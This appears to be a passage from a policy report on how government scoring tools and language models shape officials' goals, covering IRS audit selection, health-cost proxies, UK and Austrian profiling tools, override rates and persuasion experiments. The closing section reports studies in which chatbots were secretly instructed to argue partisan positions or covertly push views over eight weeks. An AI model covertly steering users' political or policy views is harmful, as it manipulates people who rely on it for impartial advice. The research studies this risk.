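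Switching the random forest to regression more than tripled the tax that audits found. Audit rates then rose with income almost throughout, much as they did under the oracle. But the share of audits that found nothing significant rose from 3.5% to 23.3%. At about 1.1 million audits a year, that increase would put over 200,000 more people through such an audit.

The comparison between the two classifiers also illustrates goal drift. The simple classifier concentrated audits on the rich. If the IRS had replaced it with the random forest as a routine improvement in accuracy, the audit burden would have shifted to middle-income people even though the written objective stayed the same.

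### Return on investment

Black and colleagues then replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time for audits in an average year. Audits of people in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by mail. When the researchers ranked returns by predicted yield per dollar spent, every model, including the regression model, selected lower-income taxpayers almost exclusively.

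Regression also lost its advantage when the researchers kept the $125 million limit but ranked returns without regard to audit cost. The returns it selected yielded $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the random forest classifier, because they were more expensive to audit and the budget covered fewer of them. An agency that adopted regression without a larger budget could therefore collect less tax than before.

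Audits of poorer people cost little partly because the IRS chose to conduct most of them by post and to treat a failure to reply as an admission of error, which saves examiners' time. A recalculation that treats these costs as fixed therefore assumes that the IRS keeps this policy.

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where audits pay best. They estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile eventually raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Those figures include deterrence, the extra tax people pay in later years because of an audit. But deterrence is similar across incomes, so it does not explain why the two studies' findings differ.

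The studies probably reached different results because they measured returns differently. Boning and colleagues used the IRS's internal accounts and estimated the return on audits across whole income groups. Black and colleagues counted only examiners' time as a cost and used a model to select the tax returns that would be most profitable to audit. An agency told to maximise its return on investment could therefore concentrate its audits on the poor or on the rich, depending on how its analysts calculated that return.

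### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers in the United States. It is refundable, so the IRS pays claimants any part of the credit that exceeds the tax they owe. Claimants are more likely than most taxpayers to be audited.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and tested their method on voter records that include race. The two figures come from separate calculations, one that should underestimate the ratio and one that should overestimate it. Among taxpayers claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4. Software selects most of these returns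 for audit without human review and does not use race, so prejudice among examiners is an unlikely cause of the disparity.

To look for another cause, Elzayn and colleagues changed the objective. Government documents describe the IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns as a search for wrongly claimed refundable credits. The researchers compared this with a search for all underreported tax, whether the error was in the credits or in the taxpayer's income. Under both objectives, they matched the IRS's audit rate for EITC claimants, about 1.45%.

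| How EITC returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims (oracle) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective reversed the disparity. The people who owed the largest unpaid sums had substantial business income but had declared so little of it that they seemed to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. A search for overclaimed credits gives them low priority because the amount they can overclaim is capped at the maximum credit, however much income they hide.

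Searching for overclaimed credits mostly turns up mistakes about children. Of the returns with the largest true overclaims, 80% listed a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, compared with 27% of those with the most underreported tax. Such mistakes were more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is one reason, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

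The objective accounted for only part of the gap between Black and other claimants. With perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points, little more than half the actual 1.96. Poor data may explain some of the remainder. The birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships lacked information about the father for 53.6% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 36.9% of those claimed by others. Better records could reduce that part of the gap without a change of objective.

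Switching the objective to total underreporting would raise the total cost of audits about tenfold. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. The additional tax found would far exceed the added cost, but the IRS would need more experienced examiners and would probably have to do fewer audits at first.

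### How the explanation changed

In the first version of their paper, Elzayn and colleagues (2023) named three policies that tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers: focusing on credits, minimising the "no-change rate" (the share of audits that find nothing to correct), and limiting audits of more complex EITC returns.

The later version attributes the disparity mainly to the focus on credits. Elzayn and colleagues found that ranking returns by the chance of an error, which keeps the no-change rate low, increased the disparity when the model targeted all underreported tax but reduced it when the model targeted overclaimed credits, as the IRS did. With all underreported tax as the target, limiting audits of returns with business income raised the share of Black taxpayers selected, but not to the level in actual IRS audits.

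The effect of one design choice thus depended on another, so researchers can blame the wrong feature if they recalculate from a model unlike the real one. The later explanation is more convincing because the simulated search for credits produced almost the same disparity as the IRS's own selections.

It is harder to say who chose the objective. The high audit rate for EITC claimants goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, according to Elzayn and colleagues. The IRS seems to have adopted the objective openly, so this is a poor example of goal drift, but the agency apparently did not know how the objective would affect Black taxpayers.

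### What the IRS has altered since

The Washington Times (2023) reported that Danny Werfel, the IRS commissioner, said in May 2023 that the agency might audit for "broader tax issues" instead of EITC claims. That September, in a letter to the Senate's finance committee, the IRS (2023) said that its internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits, two pilots of new selection methods, and a change in how its risk score used information about where children live. The agency had developed the new scoring between 2020 and 2022, according to Werfel's *Prepared Remarks* (2023), so it was not a response to the study.

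The IRS division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a drop of 53%, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA. The reduction spares many Black claimants an audit, but a shorter audit list drawn up with the same objective could be just as racially unbalanced.

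Only one of the two pilots tests a different objective. It selects returns by looking for errors in business expenses; it began in August 2024, with preliminary results due in June 2025. The other uses machine learning to find credit errors more accurately. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

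The IRS's measure of success may also hinder a change of objective. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency judged its main selection system chiefly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without changing the return. By that measure, an audit is a success if the taxpayer never replies, and IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The agency also uses past results to plan future audits, so it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters rather than people who owe tax. It agreed to also calculate the rate without these cases. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), part of a Treasury advisory committee, wrote that the IRS had begun choosing the "most productive" cases from one group of EITC returns as they arrived, but whether that helps depends on what the agency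 counts as productive.

Staff cuts make the more expensive audits harder to carry out. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS". CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5bn less in fiscal 2025. With fewer examiners, managers have more reason to rely on cheap postal audits, even if a pilot shows that business audits bring in more tax.

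### Health cost in place of need

The best-known recalculation of this kind is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, where Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The tool used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

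The tool scored patients by their predicted costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have exposed the problem, because they were about equally accurate for both groups. When the researchers trained models to predict illness instead, using measures such as the number of chronic conditions, the group with the highest scores included more Black patients.

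This recalculation comes closer than the tax studies to showing that an objective was wrong. The extra help was meant for patients with the greatest needs, and cost was only a convenient way to find them. Santa Clara County's housing tool similarly uses a stand-in for need, and could be tested the same way if the county had a good measure of need. The tax objectives are harder to judge because recovering wrongly paid credits and collecting unpaid tax are both legitimate aims.

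### What a new list leaves out

A recalculation changes the model and assumes that people behave as before. That is reasonable for selecting EITC audits, since software makes most of the choices. It would be unreasonable for bail, where judges often override recommendations, so a new list of defendants to release would not show how many a judge would actually release. Even at the IRS, examiners who normally check where children live might find less hidden business income than the research examiners did.

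Taxpayers can also respond to how they are audited. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that face-to-face audits generally make people more compliant afterwards, while postal audits sometimes make them less so. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the IRS could cut the cost of business audits by conducting more of them by post, as it is doing in its pilot. A recalculation would include the savings but leave out any tax lost in later years.

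Even research audits miss some evasion by high earners, so the tax studies may underestimate what audits of the rich could find. The IRS keeps its selection formulas secret to stop taxpayers from gaming them, so outsiders can't easily check how closely a simulated model matches the real one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research.

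These studies compare objectives over a single period, so they cannot show that an agency's goals have changed, although an overseer could repeat the comparison each time a tool changed. They also cannot show which objective is right. Even ranking by total unpaid tax is not neutral, because it gives no weight to deterring small errors or to leaving honest people alone. In the example, auditing A and B instead of D and B would reduce expected net revenue by $5,200 and the expected number of needless audits from 0.9 to 0.3. Whether that is worth it depends on how much an honest taxpayer's trouble should count, which can't be determined from the tax records.

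## Fieldwork and internal documents on tools in daily use

Researchers can recalculate a list to see who would be at the top under a different objective, but they have to make assumptions about how staff would use it. Manuals and training guides show what an agency expects of its staff, while interviews, observation and transcripts show some of what staff actually do. Agencies seldom volunteer this material. Outsiders know about the main British example largely because the campaign group Privacy International spent a year asking for the manuals.

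### How IPIC chooses the next case

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to organise immigration enforcement work. Its description of the tool, given in a dispute over how much of the manuals it had to release, appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information and data protection.

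IPIC runs on "business rules" that the Home Office develops in-house, and no part of it learns from past data. Each rule includes or excludes people according to set conditions, then recommends the next action for a caseworker to consider. The Home Office keeps the real conditions secret, but a hypothetical rule might select people whose last appeal failed more than three months ago and who hold a valid passport, and recommend considering their return. Each rule searches the widest possible pool of records. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool returns the results in order of priority.

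The Home Office says its immigration recommendation tool saves staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider". Suggesting what staff consider next is a very direct form of agenda-setting power. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK*, the recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal, voluntary departure and denial of services, and users can filter cases by ten criteria, including location. The group says they can also filter by nationality. The documents in Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include separate reference manuals for managers and caseworkers, so a caseworker may be judging recommendations from a list that a manager has already narrowed.

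The two sides disagree about which decisions the tool affects. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* cites training materials that mention bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to European citizens. The Home Office replies that IPIC never recommends whether to grant an application or release someone on bail, and only suggests which case a caseworker should take forward. The ICO read the unredacted documents and agreed with the Home Office.

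Even on the Home Office's account, the tool has considerable power. When it argued for keeping the criteria secret, the department told the ICO that people who knew them could make their own cases "extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement. If so, ranking someone at the bottom of the list has much the same result as deciding to leave them alone, although no official makes that decision. The department also says that staff weigh the same factors when they sort cases by hand, so the tool's list may differ little from one they would have drawn up themselves. The manuals don't show whether it does.

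Secrecy also makes a change of priorities hard to see from outside. The Home Office withheld details of the filters partly because they could reveal which types of case it had prioritised or was about to prioritise. A minister could properly order such a change, but a manager could also make one by adjusting a filter to clear a backlog, and people outside the department could not tell which had happened. The department checks a random sample of its data and rules once a year, which could catch a rule that selects the wrong people but not necessarily one that works as written and serves an aim nobody approved.

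### More effort to reject than to accept

Caseworkers have to explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that people with backlogs to clear will accept recommendations because accepting is easier.

The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that its user guides encourage staff to reject one if the action isn't appropriate. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation still has to enter the action in a separate casework system. The department says a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant.

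That last step weakens the complaint somewhat. Accepting a recommendation may lead to more work than writing a sentence to reject it, so it is unclear which choice takes less effort. But the absence of targets for acceptance is only partly reassuring. A target for the number of cases completed could also push staff to accept recommendations, since explaining a rejection takes time away from the next case.

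Asking staff why they rejected a recommendation is sensible, because their explanations help the people who write the rules see where a rule is failing. Those people would also learn from the reasons staff accept recommendations. Asking for a reason in a random sample of all cases, whether staff accepted or rejected the recommendation, would provide both kinds of information without making it harder to disagree than to agree.

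The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool restricts its users more directly. Officials review every three months whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Privacy International, the tool lets them only accept or reject a recommendation, which is typically either to continue the tag or to move the person to a device that isn't fitted to the body. If this is accurate, an official who thinks the person needs no tracking cannot choose that option in the tool. An automated "harm score" sets the minimum time on the tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the department used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

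### What the regulator has said

Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. It argued that human review was inadequate, that the Home Office had not told people how the tools used their data, and that filtering by nationality could amount to direct discrimination. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through the tools, or at least to comply with data-protection law.

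Computer Weekly's headline reported an investigation, but four months after the complaint, Privacy International was still hoping that the ICO would investigate (*International Migrants Day 2025*, 2025). Before the complaint, in the November 2024 ruling, the ICO had accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and involves no profiling.

That view deserves limited weight here because the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents, and it relied on the department's explanations and on user guides. Only evidence of how staff behave can show whether they would follow a guide's instruction to reject bad recommendations. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions makes a similar distinction by requiring human involvement to be active rather than tokenistic, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making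 guidance*. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, still described IPIC as opaque in October 2026.

### Austria sorts job seekers into three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, published far more about its tool than the Home Office has about IPIC. In 2018, the AMS announced that it would use a statistical model to estimate each job seeker's chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) examines the technical and policy documents, so it is evidence about the system's design.

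The model used records such as a person's age, sex, education, health limitations and previous employment. It predicted the person's chance of getting at least three months of unsubsidised work within the next seven months, and of getting at least six months of such work within two years. The AMS used these predictions to sort people into three groups.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
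| High chances | Short-term prediction above 66% | Little beyond help with the job search |
| Medium chances | Everyone else | Most of the training and other costly programmes |
| Low chances | Long-term prediction below 25% | Cheaper counselling and support, with fewer costly courses |

To use its budget efficiently, the AMS planned to concentrate spending on the middle group. People in the top group would probably find jobs anyway, and the AMS expected expensive programmes to achieve little for the bottom group. Advisers still made the final decision, and the AMS described the model's output as a second opinion.

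But neither prediction shows how much a course would help. Suppose a course would raise one person's chance of a job from 15% to 27% and another's from 50% to 56%. The first person would gain twice as much, but a rule based on the starting chance would tend to send the second on the course. To spend its budget efficiently, the AMS needed to estimate how much each programme would improve different people's chances, rather than just who was likely to find work.

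Even with better estimates, a service would have to choose between getting as many people as possible into work and giving priority to those with the worst prospects, and the two aims would sometimes favour different people. In the version of the model published in 2018, being a woman, being over 50 or having a health impairment lowered a person's score, and caring responsibilities lowered it for women only. The grouping rule made a disadvantage in the labour market a reason to spend less on someone's training, although the AMS could defend the weights as an accurate description of that market.

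This was closer to instructed change than to goal drift, because the leaders of the AMS chose the grouping and defended it in public. The dispute over their legal authority to use the system went to court. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS from using the system from January 2021, when the AMS had planned to introduce it nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, partly because advisers would make the final decisions. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It accepted that the AMS could in principle process job seekers' data for its legal tasks, but wanted the lower court to establish how far the calculated chances would determine what advisers did.

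The court was asking how advisers used the system, but the evidence was mostly about its design because advisers had worked with it only in a trial phase. Advisers who are told to treat a score as a second opinion may do so when they have an hour for each client, but not when they have ten minutes.

### Poland's clerks almost never changed a profile

Poland put a system for profiling unemployed people into daily use in 2014. Clerks in its job centres asked each unemployed person 24 questions, and a computer assigned the person to one of three profiles. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015).

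The law set out what help people in each profile could receive. People in the first profile, whom the system judged almost ready to work, were mainly offered job placements and advice. Those in the second could receive most of the available support, including training. The third profile was for people furthest from employment and gave access to only a few special programmes, which many job centres did not run. About a third of unemployed people ended up in it. A clerk who thought someone in the third profile needed an ordinary training course had to change the person's profile before arranging one.

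The Polish government presented the profiling system's result as advice that clerks could change, and they changed it in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, reported in 2019 that clerks lacked time to consider the details, feared trouble with supervisors and believed the process was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than a minister, should have set the rules on what data the system used, and the government abolished profiling in 2019.

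### How to read an override rate

The Polish figure looks like proof that the computer was making the decisions. It may well have been, but the figure alone can't show it. An override requires an official to disagree with the tool and then to act on the disagreement. If *D* is the share of cases in which officials would disagree, and *k* is the share of those disagreements that they let pass, then

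override rate = *D* × (1 − *k*).

A record of overrides gives the product of *D* and *k*, but not the value of either. All of the following are compatible with a rate of 0.58%.

| Profiles clerks would have disagreed with | Disagreements they let pass |
|---|---|
| 0.58% | 0% |
| 2% | 71% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 30% | 98% |

In the first row, the clerks decide independently and agree with the tool's advice. In the last row, they nearly always defer to it. The details of the Polish system make the lower rows more believable, since a tool based on 24 standard questions is unlikely to match a clerk's own judgement more than 99% of the time. But this inference depends on what is known about the questionnaire and the clerks' working conditions, and a system that gave better advice could produce the same rate without any deference. To estimate *D*, an agency would need to know what its staff would have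 decided without seeing the recommendation.

Low counts can also mean that staff have no workable way to object. When the Home Office introduced Helios, a border watch-list system unrelated to IPIC, in October 2024, it provided no dedicated way to report inaccurate records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). In ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the corrections. The department acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. A count of successful corrections would therefore have made the data look more accurate than they were.

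Some staff act on their disagreement with a tool before it produces its advice. A Polish clerk chose how to put each question and which of the standard answers to record. If she entered answers that led to the profile she wanted, the computer's result would match her judgement and no override would appear. *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2021), describes related behaviour among police officers and court staff, some of whom put off using predictive tools and some of whom obscured the data that went into them. Brayne and Christin concluded that the tools had moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation instead of removing it.

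An override rate also covers only the cases the tool puts forward. If IPIC ranks someone's file so low that no caseworker opens it, no one can accept or reject the tool's recommendation.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers check whether staff were more likely to reject a tool's recommendations when the tool was wrong. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. This is much better evidence of independent judgement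 than a high override rate, because staff who rejected recommendations at random could also have a high rate.

Direction matters as well. At ICE, a single override rate would have concealed that officers' disagreement with the tool ran almost entirely towards detention.

### Staff who use a score for their own purposes

Fieldwork often shows officials working with a tool or around it. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed Allegheny County's call screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Their screening tool's score predicts whether a court or agency will remove a child from home within two years, but the screeners were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now. Many knew about this mismatch, and it affected how much they relied on the score.

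This is direct evidence that officials do not simply adopt whatever objective the software contains. The screeners could say how the tool's aim differed from their own. They also had information the model lacked, such as what the caller had said and why the caller might be saying it. But Kawakami and colleagues found that pressure from the organisation also influenced how staff used the tool. An employee whose managers track disagreements with the score can follow it more often without changing her own view of what matters, and the agency's decisions would change as a result.

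Martin Eiermann and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of child-welfare discussions, which record what workers said while making decisions rather than what they remembered afterwards. They found that workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This makes sense because a middling score gives little reason to change course. The designers had supplied a graded scale, but in practice workers paid attention only to extreme scores.

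An average over all cases could then be misleading. If most scores fall in the middle, the tool might appear to have almost no influence while still having a large effect on the families with the highest scores. Transcripts can also miss the tool's influence, because people don't say everything they are thinking. A worker may read a score of 11, never mention it, and begin the discussion a little less worried than she would have been. Like Green and Chen's laboratory participants, she may not notice the change.

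Sino Esthappan interviewed judges in four American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) and found that they cited pretrial risk scores selectively to justify sanctions. A judge who already wanted to detain someone could point to a high score. When the score didn't support the decision the judge wanted, the judge could easily say that the tool had left out something important, which was sometimes true.

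This shows officials using the tool selectively to serve their own goals, but the tool may still have affected their decisions. Suppose a judge is undecided about 100 defendants, 30 of whom have high scores. If the judge cites the score to detain 10 of those 30 and ignores the low scores of the other 70, the tool has added 10 detentions and prevented none. The judge's priorities haven't changed, but the score has made it easier to act on those that favour detention. Similar protection from blame may explain why Kentucky's judges became more lenient, though here it favours detention.

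Interviews with judges are weak evidence of how much a score influences their detention decisions. Judges value their independence and have reason to say they use the tool rather than obey it. A researcher can learn from an interview how a judge explains a decision, but not whether the judge would have detained the same person without the score.

### Why none of this gives the size of an effect

The IPIC manuals establish that users must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They can't show how often this requirement changes a decision. Similarly, the Austrian documents show where the AMS meant to send its training budget, but not how often advisers would have moved someone into another group. Documents are good evidence of what a tool makes easy or impossible. They also record who approved it, which an experiment usually cannot establish and which matters a great deal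 in distinguishing goal drift from instructed change.

Observation and interviews bring researchers closer to the decisions. They can reveal that screeners distrust a tool's objective or that nobody discusses a middling score, which researchers working only from administrative records might never think to look for. But the people who agree to take part and the offices that let researchers in may be unusual. More importantly, each discussion happens only once, with the score present, so researchers can't compare it with the same discussion without the score.

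A researcher can supply that comparison by withholding the tool in randomly chosen cases. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills did this with a child-protection tool in *Better Together?* and found that access to it reduced injuries to children. Their analysis of the text of the workers' team discussions suggested that the tool left workers freer to concentrate on other details of the report. An override count would have missed that effect, because the tool seems to have changed what workers discussed as well as whether they agreed with it. The fall in injuries suggests that they became better at achieving a goal they already had.

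## Experiments and pilots with language models that suggest policy options

Scoring tools rank cases or choose from actions that people listed in advance, whereas a language model can write the list itself. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes how such models can help policymakers collect, interpret and synthesise material and draft documents. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, officials increasingly use them to gather evidence and suggest policies.

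Suppose the director of the invented benefits office asks a language model how to reduce wrongful payments. She gets six options, a paragraph of evidence on each and a draft memo. The order of the options may influence her, as may a savings figure next to "home visits" and the words "evidence is mixed" next to "help line". An auditor could find and question the 20% threshold in the office's fraud model, but the memo has no such number. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to give answers that people rate as helpful, and neither objective specifies how much an honest claimant's trouble should count. Any judgement about that is spread across dozens of wording choices and may change if she asks again.

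The setter model gives reasons to expect language models to have opposite effects. If the director dislikes the six options, she can ask for ten more in seconds. This lowers *c*, the effort of adding an option, and so weakens whoever wrote the first list. But if the language model tends to leave out certain kinds of action, the ten new options will probably omit them too. She still has to think of those herself, and after reading a long, fluent list she may believe she doesn't need to.

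### Partisan advice on a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to play the mayor of a city. Each participant divided leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, sent the plan to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed it to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally.

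People moved money towards the chatbot's side even when it was not their own. The largest shifts, in percentage points of the budget, were these:

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes might have happened with any chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative one clearly affected Democrats' spending on education and veterans, but its effects on their safety and welfare spending could be due to chance. Among Republicans, the liberal chatbot clearly affected spending on safety and education.

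The experiment did not record what participants believed about each service, so, like Green and Chen's, it leaves open whether their goals changed or only their beliefs. A Democrat who gave veterans more money might have come to care more about them, or might have learned from the chatbot that their services were short of funds. A changed budget still looks more like a change of goals than an extra detention does, because a budget is close to a direct statement of priorities. In the transcripts, all three chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but emphasised different considerations. The conservative one, for example, talked more about security. Repeating that safety matters adds no facts about the police, which makes a change in priorities somewhat more likely.

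About 54% of the people who used a partisan chatbot recognised its bias, and their budgets moved about as much as those of the people who did not. The groups were too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave modest protection. Still, telling officials to watch for slanted advice may not be enough to protect them. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, which an official short of time might also do.

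### Arguments about defence spending

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 336 people who discussed American defence spending with a chatbot. One version argued for more spending, one for less, and one stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, support for defence spending rose by 0.18 points after conversations with the first version, and fell by 0.44 after the second and 0.25 after the neutral one. Only the pro-spending version's effect differed reliably from the neutral version's.

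Support for defence fell among participants who used the neutral chatbot, which is awkward for an agency that wants an impartial tool. A balanced conversation about military budgets may remind people of schools and hospitals that need money, and so lower their support for defence without arguing against it. The drop was not statistically significant by itself, so it may also be due to chance.

Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can change preferences, because all three chatbots drew on the same facts. But they instructed the two slanted chatbots to convince the participant, so the experiment tested framing and argument together. They also report a backfire effect, in which people respond to an argument by moving further the other way, but their figures offer little support for it. Of 35 conservatives who heard the case for less spending, 12 ended up wanting more, but so did 9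 of the 35 who used the neutral chatbot. Liberals who heard the case for more spending were slightly less likely to lower their preferred spending than those in the neutral group.

### A moral outlook that carries over to policy

A model might affect people's policy views without mentioning policy, by changing how they reason about right and wrong. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that forbid certain acts, and the other from whatever does the most good overall. In the first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one version, and their reasoning shifted towards that version's. Most of the shift remained two weeks later. However, participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions rather than changed their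 outlook.

The second experiment tested whether the shift carried over to other questions. It had 274 American participants, about a third of whom answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and limits on gun ownership. The rule-based version strengthened people's commitment to moral rules, and people with a stronger commitment gave almost all the proposals less support. The other version changed people's moral reasoning but had no consistent effect on their policy views. Lyu and colleagues suggest that endorsing a new policy feels like an act that could break a moral rule, whereas leaving things alone does not. A model that used rule-based reasoning would make the status quo look better and any reform harder to pass.

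The evidence that moral outlook affects policy views is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed moral outlook. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots, so they can attribute the change in outlook to the chatbots, but they did not randomly assign outlook. People who take moral rules more seriously may oppose legal abortion or euthanasia for another reason, such as religion, which would produce the same correlation.

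If the effect is real, it could clearly lead to goal drift. A developer might give a general-purpose model a cautious moral outlook for reasons unrelated to government. An agency that bought the model for drafting could then become more reluctant to change its policies, even though no one there had considered whether it should be.

### Covert argument over eight weeks

All three studies made people discuss the subject with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built an AI assistant and, after a month of ordinary use, randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For one group, the assistant argued for eight weeks against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening.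 Others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert arguments had little effect partly because people rarely encountered them. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than others.

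An official who asks a model for ways to reduce homelessness raises the topic herself, so the 1-point result probably understates how much a slanted policy tool could influence her. The 21-point result is probably too high, because the chatbot was instructed to change people's minds and the researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards. An official normally has colleagues, a supervisor and time to reconsider.

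A smaller test in the same study is closer to an official's use of a policy tool, because the topic was assigned and the assistant's slant was undisclosed. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented a favourable view of it to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. However, opinions about social media may be easier to change than a department's position on housing.

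Velez and colleagues argue that commercial pressure limits covert persuasion, because people who used the slanted assistant were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That protection is weaker in government, where officials often have to use whatever their department has bought.

The choice of supplier could matter too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Fisher and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 may understate how persuasive a current model could be if somebody instructed it to argue for a side.

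### Few trials with civil servants

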